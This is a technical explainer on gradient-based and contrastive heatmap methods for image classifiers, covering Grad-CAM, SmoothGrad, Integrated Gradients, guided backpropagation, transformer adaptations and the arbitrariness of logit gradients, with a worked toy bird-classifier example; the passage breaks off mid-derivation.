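# Gradient-based and contrastive explanations of image classifiers

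## Classifiers, gradients and the questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Most gradient-based explanation methods began with convolutional neural networks, a long-established type of classifier that scans an image with small learned filters. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) cites a human accuracy of 94.9 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five guesses allowed per picture; neural networks had already passed that figure. But a classifier outputs only a label and a score, without a reason for them, and reading the reason from the network's parameters is impractical. A person can follow each test separately in a decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple tests, whereas a neural network learns its features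 together with the interactions among them and may have many millions of parameters.

A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which an output changes when one quantity changes slightly. Gradient-based methods compute gradients backwards through a network to find which parts of an image, or which features inside the network, an output is sensitive to. The result is usually a heatmap, an image-sized map of scores showing how much each region matters to the output. A contrastive explanation shows why the network predicted one class rather than another, without changing the image.

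### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. At every location the layer multiplies the surrounding patch of the image by the filter's weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. In the notation of *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a review of the field, the patch at location (i, j) is x(i,j), filter k has weights w(k) and bias b(k), and the response is

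a(i,j,k) = max(0, w(k) · x(i,j) + b(k)).

The responses from one filter form a grid called an activation map, and the filter's place in the layer is called a channel. The map has high values where a patch of the input matches the filter's pattern. The next layer takes these maps as input, so deeper filters respond to larger and more abstract patterns, while the maps keep the rough layout of the image.

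The network has to turn the last set of maps into one score per class. Earlier designs unrolled the maps into a long list and passed it through fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which reduces each map to its average. Averaging has no parameters to fit, and it discards position, so a bill in the left corner gives the same number as the same bill in the right corner. That design had one map per class, and the averages went straight into the final step. Many later networks keep more maps and place one layer of class weights after the averaging.

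All the calculations that follow use a small network of this later form, invented for illustration. Its three channels correspond to a pink body, long legs and a flat bill, and its three classes are spoonbill, flamingo and crane. The input is a photograph of a spoonbill, and the last activation maps have four cells each.

| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
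| Pink body | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Long legs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Flat bill | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pooled values are therefore z = (2, 1, 1). Channels in real networks seldom match nameable parts of an animal this neatly; AlRegib and Prabhushankar stress that a trained network's features are entangled.

Each class has one weight per channel. The class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is the sum of the pooled values, each multiplied by its channel's weight. For spoonbill, the logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.

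| Class | Weight for body | Weight for legs | Weight for bill | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.705 |
| Flamingo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.260 |
| Crane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.035 |

The probabilities come from the softmax function. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one. With y(c) for the logit of class c and p(c) for its probability,

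p(c) = exp(y(c)) / Σ exp(y(j)), summed over all classes j.

Here the three exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, and their total is 77.4. In the university lecture slides *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, Wehrwein interprets the scores as unnormalised log probabilities. The final probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the last column of the table, and the ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. Spoonbill's logit is 1 higher than flamingo's, so spoonbill is e, or about 2.7, times as probable.

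### Loss and backpropagation

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels in a set of example images. Counting mistakes would be the obvious measure of fit, but the count stays flat under almost every small change of the weights, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives training no direction. The usual substitute is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class:

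L = −ln p(label).

The loss is 0.35 if the example image is labeled spoonbill, 1.35 if labeled flamingo, and 3.35 if labeled crane.

Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss, working from the output towards the input. At each layer it applies the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output by the layer's local derivative to get the derivative with respect to its input. The first step gives the derivative with respect to the logit of class c, which is p(c) − t(c), where t(c) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With spoonbill as the label, that gives −0.295 for spoonbill, 0.260 for flamingo and 0.035 for crane. Training then replaces each parameter θ with θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is a small step size that the engineer chooses. This moves against the gradient, so it would push the spoonbill logit up and the other two down.

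### Where to read the gradient

Training needs derivatives only for the parameters, but the backward pass also computes them for the activations and can continue to the image. It can start from a logit as easily as from a loss. The meaning of the derivatives depends on where they are taken.

The gradient at the pixels, called the input gradient, has one value for each colour value in the image. Each measures how much the chosen output would change if that colour value changed slightly. This differs from how much the pixel added to the score. In a purely linear scorer, a black pixel (value zero) adds nothing, yet its gradient equals its weight and may be large. The input gradient has the full resolution of the image, but a single pixel means little to a person.

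Activation gradients have one value for each cell of each activation map. Each value measures how much the output would change if that map's feature appeared slightly more strongly at that location. The maps are coarser than the image, and their contents are more abstract. In the short course *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its features already relate to the classes and any fully connected layers after it lose the spatial layout. Grad-CAM, the most widely used method of this kind, weights the activation maps of that layer by their averaged gradients.

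The weight gradient has one value per parameter and no image layout. It measures how the loss would change if the network's weights changed while the image stayed the same. In the last layer of the running example, the gradient for the weight that connects channel k to class c is (p(c) − t(c)) × z(k), the error at the output multiplied by the strength of the feature. A researcher can compute it for any label, including a wrong one. With the label flamingo on the spoonbill photograph, it describes the direction the weights would have to move for the network to call this image a flamingo. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) defines the contrast between two classes as that required change. Other researchers use the size of weight gradients to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data.

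All of these gradients are local. They describe the effect of very small changes around one image and one set of parameters, so they may not predict the effect of a large change, such as painting out the whole bill.

### Three questions about one prediction

Two heatmaps of the same photograph can differ because they answer different questions. AlRegib and Prabhushankar sort explanation methods by the question they answer: "Why P?", "What if?" or "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the class that the network predicted and Q is another class.

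For a photograph of a spoonbill, their illustrative answer to "Why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's pink, round body and straight beak. These features accompany the prediction but don't single it out, since a flamingo has much the same body shape and colour. They therefore call such an answer an observed correlation rather than a cause.

"What if?" questions concern hypothetical situations. For example, if a photograph shows a bullmastiff and a cat, one can ask what the network would have based its decision on if the dog had not been there. The heatmap then shifts to the cat. Other "What if?" questions concern altered features, such as a dog with a longer neck. One family of methods answers these by producing a counterfactual image, a minimally changed picture that the network assigns to a different class, Q.

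An ornithologist who asks "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" already knows that both birds are pink, so a heatmap of the body doesn't help. Highlighting the neck does, because the spoonbill lacks the flamingo's S-shaped neck. The 2023 course adds that the birds' legs also differ but aren't highlighted, so the ornithologist learns of a gap in what the network has picked up. A child who has never heard of either bird couldn't make that check, and "Why spoonbill?" is a better question for the child. Another toy question from the course, "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", shows a limit. The course's formal account requires the alternative class, Q, to be one the network has learned, and a network trained only on birds has no fox logit to backpropagate.

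In their terminology, "observed" means that the explanation comes after the decision and nobody manipulates the image to test what produced it. They give a practical reason for this restriction with an example from geology, where a network labels faults and salt domes in a cross-section of rock beneath the Netherlands and no one can rearrange the rock to see what happens. Without such a test, the heatmap remains a hypothesis about which regions mattered. A derivative describes exactly how an output responds to a tiny change, but only a test can show whether the prediction would stay the same if a highlighted region were removed.

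AlRegib and Prabhushankar also claim that answering all three questions gives a complete explanation. For a network with two classes, they start from the fact that the probabilities of P and Q sum to one. They split each probability into a part that goes with the features behind that class and a part that goes with all remaining features, then match the four parts to the three questions. But the split holds for any set of features, and the two parts for a class always add up to that class's probability, so one can grow only as the other shrinks. An explanation therefore cannot maximise all four parts, although the argument requires it to. The three questions are useful for sorting methods, but the derivation does not rule out a fourth question.

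### The alternative behind a why-question

The contrastive question comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) begins with a causal model, on which people explain an event by giving its causes. Any event has a great many causes, so Lipton asked which of them explain it. In a related paper, *Making a Difference*, he uses the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. The effect is the same in both cases, but the explanation changes with the alternative, which Lipton calls the foil.

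His rule for a good answer, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes from the 1990 paper, is to cite a difference, meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. He rejects a simpler account on which one explains P and then observes that P excludes Q. That account would make every explanation of P serve equally well against every Q. Any explanation of why a network output "spoonbill" would also explain why it did not output "flamingo", but a pink body does not help to tell the two birds apart. In the running example, the body channel has a weight of 1 for both birds and 0 for the crane.

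Lipton concedes that the rule works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare, such as India in two different years. But an image classifier has one image and two candidate labels. A comparison is still possible because the network computes a score for both labels from the same features, so one can look for the difference between the two computations.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, brought these ideas to the designers of AI systems. Its central finding is that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened instead of some Q, called the foil, even if they don't mention Q. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael do it. "She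 was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but a poor one if the person was wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. A foil also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention six legs, without going through eyes, wings and stingers. This advantage is lost if the foil is just "not P", because, as Lipton showed, the answer would then have to list all the causes of P. Giving full explanations of both P and Q doesn't help either, because the person still has to find the difference.

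Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, holding that some people ask a plain "why" out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben also doubted the thesis, and thought that traditional theories could handle contrasts in any case. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes views ranging from the claim that all scientific explanations are contrastive to the claim that none genuinely is. The case for contrastive heatmaps requires only the weaker claim that people often have an alternative in mind, which has experimental support.

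*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) examines how listeners infer the unstated foil of a why-question. The study gave 200 people fifteen short scenes. One group chose the alternative that someone who asked, for example, "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. The three judgements overlap a good deal, and the scenes concern everyday actions, so applying the result to image labels is an analogy. If it holds, the natural Q is a class that the viewer thinks the picture could have shown, which may not be the class with the network's second-highest logit. Software that has to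 guess Q for a thousand-class network must choose among 999 candidates, and it may guess badly. Four language models were given the same task with three options per scene, and Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and the two smaller models in 6 and 5, so it is safer to let the person who asks name Q.

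## Making a heatmap for one class

A person with no alternative in mind asks "Why P?", and the usual answer is a heatmap for the predicted class alone. Six procedures dating from 2013 to 2017 cover most of current practice, and most of them were meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. All six start from one number at the output, here the logit y(c) of class c, although a probability would also work. The computation they require is easiest to count in backward passes, where one pass is one run of backpropagation from the output to the layer of interest.

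### The plain input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In such a classifier the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

y(c) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂y(c)/∂x at x₀.

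The input gradient w takes the place of the weights. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

heat(pixel) = max over red, green and blue of |∂y(c)/∂x|.

Making a heatmap for one class takes one backward pass. The team expected the pixels with the highest values to lie on the object, and tested this by entering a 2013 competition for drawing boxes around objects. They used pixels in the top 5 per cent of the heatmap as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background. A segmentation program then extended both regions by colour, because the heatmap may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4 per cent of images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained without boxes,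 but it also shows that the gradient follows the object only loosely.

The heatmap also depends on how the gradients are displayed. In photographs, the sign of a gradient often reflects the lighting, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. Absolute values therefore give clearer maps for photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is informative. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest, and the heatmap may come out almost black unless the software caps them, for instance at the 99th percentile. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports these observations and the main complaint about the plain gradient, which is that its maps are noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image for no visible reason.

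### Gradient times input

A gradient measures sensitivity, and people often want to know about contribution. Multiplying the two together is the cheapest remedy:

heat(i) = x(i) × ∂y(c)/∂x(i).

The last layer of the running example is linear, so the products for body, legs and bill add up exactly to the spoonbill logit of 4.

In a deep network, the products at the pixels need not add up to the score, because the gradient is accurate only near the image. Multiplying by the pixel values also gives zero heat to every pixel whose value is zero. If black is stored as zero, the heatmap will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Multiplication also makes the photograph's own edges appear in the heatmap, so although the result looks sharper than the plain gradient, some of the sharpness may come from the photograph alone. The method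 still takes one backward pass.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues looked for the source of the noise by changing an image by amounts too small to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply from one version to the next. They suggested that the gradient at one exact image is partly an accident of that image and that a local average would be more meaningful. SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their gradients:

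heat(i) = (1/n) × Σ ∂y(c)/∂x(i), evaluated at x + ε for n draws of ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. It takes n backward passes. A σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

The team compared the maps by eye for 200 random images and found the smoothed ones more coherent than the plain ones. They pointed out that they had no ground truth to measure against. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, in which case averaging hides part of what the network uses.

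Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. This result no longer holds when implementations take absolute values before averaging, as many do. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that noise can also push pixels outside the permitted brightness range, where the network has never had an input, and that these samples add noise of their own. The probability of leaving the valid range was as high as 12.6 per cent.

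### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Some faults remain however many noisy copies one averages. Write ReLU(u) for the max(0, u) step of a convolutional layer, and take the one-input network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad also gives almost 0, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never brings the input below 1. Yet x is the only input, and the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. In a photograph, it can happen when a feature is so clear that making it slightly fainter doesn't change the score.

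Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided the flat region by starting somewhere else. They chose a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black picture, and faded the real image in from there along a straight line, collecting gradients on the way. With F for the output being explained and s for the fraction of the way travelled, the Integrated Gradients value of input i is

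IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x(i) ds, with the gradient taken at x′ + s(x − x′).

In the example, the path from baseline 0 to x = 2 passes through the points 2s. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

This agreement follows from a property of Integrated Gradients called completeness, which means that the values for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). At each small step along the path, the change in F is the sum over inputs of the gradient times that input's change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up all the steps gives the total change in F. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m points, each requiring one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points brought the sum within 5 per cent of the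 integral. They advise checking the total and raising m if it is off.

Completeness fixes the total attribution, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), where F is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together and each gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), only the second input changes, so it gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both answers are valid because each explains a change from a different starting point.

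For photographs, the black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball. Wherever the image is black, x(i) − x′(i) is zero, so the black tip of a flamingo's bill gets no credit. A white baseline would credit the tip but ignore pure white plumage. Other options are a blurred copy, the average training image (a uniform grey for ImageNet) or an average of the results from many training images, called Expected Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should get a score near zero from the network and contain no signal. The first condition isn't enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its elephant score down to zero, and traces of that change would then show up in the heatmap. A baseline is a comparison image, unlike Q, which is a comparison class.

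The straight line also needs a defence, since any path between the two images would satisfy completeness. The 2017 paper argued that only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements, each from a different set of conditions. Someone who rejects those conditions can still reject the method. If F is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called preferring one result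 over the other somewhat subjective.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation instead addresses noisy maps by changing how the backward pass treats each ReLU. Let u be the ReLU's input when the network classified the image, and g the signal that reaches the ReLU from above during the backward pass. An ordinary gradient passes g on only if u was positive. Deconvolution, an older technique, passes g on only if g is positive. Guided backpropagation passes g on only if both u and g are positive.

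| Rule | Passes g on if | u = 2, g = −3 | u = −2, g = 3 | u = 2, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | u > 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Deconvolution | g > 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | u > 0 and g > 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The method takes one backward pass, and its heatmap often looks like a clean line drawing of the object. Smilkov and colleagues compared four methods and found that this one produced the sharpest maps, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and seemed the worst at separating two objects in one picture.

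This happens partly because guided backpropagation discards negative signals in the backward pass, so the numbers that reach the image are no longer derivatives of the score. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 for every input. Its gradient is correctly 0. Guided backpropagation drops the negative branch, keeps the positive one and assigns 1 to any positive x, although x has no effect on the output. It also doesn't fix saturation, because no signal passes back through a ReLU that was switched off. And it fails randomisation tests, because the heatmap looks much the same after a researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers.

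### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far produce one value per pixel. *Grad-CAM* (gradient-weighted class activation mapping, 2016) produces a coarser heatmap because it stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. An earlier method, class activation mapping, was similar but worked only for networks that pool their feature maps and then apply one layer of class weights. *Grad-CAM* extended it to networks with fully connected layers and to models that caption images or answer questions about them.

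In the notation of the previous section, a(i,j,k) is the response of channel k at cell (i, j). The first step averages the gradient of the logit over the Z cells of each channel to get one weight per channel:

g(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y(c)/∂a(i,j,k), summed over all cells.

The second step adds up the activation maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i,j) = max(0, Σ g(k) × a(i,j,k)), summed over all channels.

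Finally the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The whole procedure takes one backward pass, and a short one.

In the running example, each pooled value is the average of four cells, so raising one cell by 1 raises the pooled value by 1/4 and the logit by a quarter of the class weight. This makes the gradient the same in every cell of a channel. For spoonbill, the weights g(k) are 0.25 for body, 0.125 for legs and 0.375 for bill. The top left cell has only a bill response of 4, so its heatmap value is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. The top right has a body response of 4, which gives 1. The bottom right has body and leg responses of 4 each, which give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying these heatmap values by four removes the fractions.

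| Class | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The average of each row is the class's logit, 4 for spoonbill and 3 for flamingo. The match is exact only because the network is linear after the last convolutional layer and has no bias terms there. Both maps highlight the body. The top right cell, which contains only pink body, has the same value in each. A viewer who sees only the spoonbill map would therefore take the body as evidence of a spoonbill, even though it supports a flamingo just as strongly.

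When fully connected layers follow the convolutions, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging it can make the heatmap misleading. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 in two cells, and the gradient is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The first cell raises the score and the second lowers it, but the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves both blank. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying the gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the channels.

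The heatmap's resolution can't exceed that of the chosen layer. The running example has four cells, so its heatmap can place the bill no more precisely than in the top left quarter. A common network such as ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid gives smooth, rounded patches whose outlines come from interpolation, not from the network. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its features are further from the classes. A short paper with the same main title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), proposed restoring the detail by combining the coarse map with a pixel-level one from guided backpropagation. Untrained people could use the combined picture to pick out the stronger of two networks that had made identical predictions. But its fine lines come from guided backpropagation and have the weaknesses already described.

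### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, so it has no activation maps in the sense used so far. ViT-B/16, a common model, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. In each layer, a step called attention passes information between all the tokens, however far apart they are in the image. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work without modification because they need only derivatives at the pixels, but Grad-CAM needs a grid.

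The usual adaptation arranges the patch tokens of a late layer according to their positions in the image and treats each component of the token vectors as a channel. The choice of layer matters because the standard ViT-B/16 computes its prediction from one extra token, so the final patch tokens don't affect the logit and their gradient is zero.

A more serious difficulty is that a token may no longer describe its own patch. Small filters in a convolutional network keep information near its original position, but nothing in a transformer forces it to stay there. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried the adaptation on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on photographs of food. Most of the heatmaps had no visible relation to the picture. The few good ones came from layers that the team had picked separately for each image, which requires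 already knowing the right answer.

Eriksson and colleagues had more success with gradient-weighted attention rollout. Each attention step produces a table of how much each token took from every other. The method multiplies each entry by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that entry and averages the tables within each layer. It then multiplies the layers' tables together, from the chosen layer back to the input, to trace information back to the patches it came from. Without the gradient, the result would be the same for every class. On a picture that the model associated with both pad thai and rice, the method highlighted noodles for the pad thai class and rice for the rice class. Eriksson and colleagues judged these maps by eye and call the method a partial solution.

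### What work since 2025 adds

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules that pass the score backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. LRP and gradients were developed separately, but *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both from a two-player game that starts at the output and moves towards the pixels. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The gradient at a pixel equals the total weight of the routes that arrive there on the first player's turn, minus the total for the second. For a network that computes 2 × ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x), with x positive, the two totals are 2 and 3 and the gradient is −1. A heatmap shows only the −1, but the game keeps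 both totals, which distinguish a pixel with no influence from one whose influences cancel out.

Changing the players' behaviour gives new backward rules. One change concentrates the routes on the strongest connections, and another steers them away from parts of the network that react strongly to noise. The team compared the resulting rule with established methods for ViT-B/16 on 565 images in which people had traced the object's outline. The table gives the share of the heatmap that falls inside the outline, and a pixel-flipping score, which measures how high the class score stays as the top-ranked pixels are altered (lower is better). AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

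| Method | Share inside outline | Pixel-flipping score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Routing game, adjusted | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

The new rule does best at keeping the heatmap inside the object's outline, but does worse than both AttnLRP and SmoothGrad on pixel flipping. These settings were the best for localisation on separate validation images, but a version selected for pixel flipping still scored 6.78, behind AttnLRP. The two measures can disagree because an outline records where a person sees the object, and the network may use other parts of the image. If it relies on the water behind a bird, a correct heatmap should extend beyond the bird's outline, and a rule that keeps it inside removes real evidence. The mathematical results are exact for ReLU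 networks, but in transformers they are exact only if one treats the attention tables as fixed.

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy of July 2026 sorts existing methods by the choices a user makes, often without noticing: what counts as a missing feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the image and what quantity to preserve when propagating backward through the network. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On their account, such a disagreement is evidence about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This leads them to a ten-item checklist of what to report, though they contribute no new method. Their approach is useful for comparing heatmaps, but it can't settle which choices are right for a given network.

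Backpropagation can also reach a different image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, asked which part of a training picture influenced a prediction on a new one. They computed the weight gradient of the loss for both pictures and measured their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

S = cos(∂L(new)/∂θ, ∂L(training)/∂θ).

They then differentiated S with respect to the pixels of the training picture, and smoothed the result with SmoothGrad, using 50 copies and 10 per cent noise. For one training picture of a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the new image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. An ordinary heatmap can show that a network relied on a bird's bill but not where it learned to do so. This method takes more computation, since the program has to differentiate through a gradient.

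### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Method | Backward passes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| See roughly where a convolutional network found evidence | Grad-CAM, or HiResCAM if fully connected layers follow | 1 | Cell size, and whether other classes give the same map |
| Find which pixels would change the score if altered slightly | Plain gradient | 1 | Saturation |
| Show fine detail, such as a thin leg or a small lesion | SmoothGrad | About 50 | Noise level, and whether the average hides real detail |
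| Divide a score among the pixels in numbers that add up | Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | The total, and a second baseline |
| Explain a vision transformer | AttnLRP, or gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1 | Several images with two known objects |

Grad-CAM is a sensible first choice for most photographs because it takes little compute and its coarse grid discourages the viewer from reading meaning into single pixels. Integrated Gradients is worth the extra computation when the size of each pixel's contribution matters. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the heatmap highlighted small lesions in the retina, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion, a detail that Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid would have blurred. Gradient times input is a reasonable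 shortcut only if zero means absence in the data, which is rarely true of photographs. Guided backpropagation may serve as an illustration, but its sharp outlines shouldn't count as evidence of what the network used.

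## Choosing which output to differentiate

So far, every heatmap has started from the logit of the class in question. It could also start from the class's probability, its log-probability or a difference between logits, and the resulting heatmaps can differ a great deal for the same network and image. Logit gradients are the more common choice in research on explanations, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which uses log-probabilities.

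### The shared shift in the logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies from image to image. Let g(x) be any function of the image x, and add it to all the logits. For every class c,

exp(y(c) + g(x)) / Σ exp(y(j) + g(x)) = exp(y(c)) / Σ exp(y(j)),

because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The old and new networks give identical probabilities for every image. Their logit gradients differ, however. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the pixels or the activations. Each ∇y(c) has become ∇y(c) + ∇g, and g was arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

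In the running example, suppose an engineer raises the body weight by 3 for all three birds. The pooled body value is 2, so every logit rises by 6, to 10, 9 and 7, and the probabilities stay at 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The Grad-CAM values for spoonbill, in the same units as before, change from 6, 4, 0 and 6 to 6, 16, 0 and 18. The bill tied for the highest value in the old map and ranks third in the new one, although the two networks would classify every photograph identically.

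The classifier's predictions therefore determine the gradient of a probability and the gradient of a difference between two logits, where g cancels, but not the heatmap of a single logit. Someone with access to a network's weights can therefore change its single-logit heatmaps without changing any prediction.

*How to Probe* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two final layers that have the same cross-entropy loss but visibly different heatmaps, one of which localises objects better. One remedy is to train the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same shift to every class's output then changes the loss, so training determines the shift.

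Logit gradients usually look sensible even though they can be arbitrary, partly because of how networks are trained. Each weight gradient in the last layer is the output error times the strength of the feature, and the errors sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of a channel's weights across classes, which starts small. A large shift shared by all classes in the last layer wouldn't reduce accuracy, but ordinary training doesn't produce one there.

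Srinivas and Fleuret proposed a different explanation, which treats exp(y(c)) as an unnormalised measure of how common an image is within class c. The logit gradient then points towards more typical images of the class, and it looks structured to the extent that the network's implicit distribution of images in the class resembles the real one. They trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra training term that either improved or worsened this resemblance. They then replaced the pixels that a heatmap ranked lowest and measured the remaining accuracy. Heatmaps from the improved version did best, followed by those from the standard network and then those from the worsened version.

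In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used gradients from every version of the network to explain the standard network alone. Gradients from the improved version identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This casts doubt on treating a logit heatmap as a description of one particular classifier, and they advise against using logit gradients for that purpose.

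### What the gradient of a probability contains

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, worked out what a heatmap shows when the backward pass starts from the probability of P. The softmax function has two kinds of derivative:

∂p(P)/∂y(P) = p(P) × (1 − p(P)), and

∂p(P)/∂y(s) = −p(P) × p(s) for each rival class s.

The chain rule multiplies each by the gradient of the corresponding logit and adds the results:

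∇p(P) = p(P) × (1 − p(P)) × ∇y(P) − p(P) × Σ p(s) ∇y(s), summed over the rivals.

The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p(P). Dividing each by that total gives weights that sum to one:

α(s) = p(s) / (1 − p(P)) = exp(y(s)) / Σ exp(y(k)), summed over all rivals k.

These weights are what softmax would return if P didn't exist. Replacing p(s) with (1 − p(P)) × α(s) gives the result:

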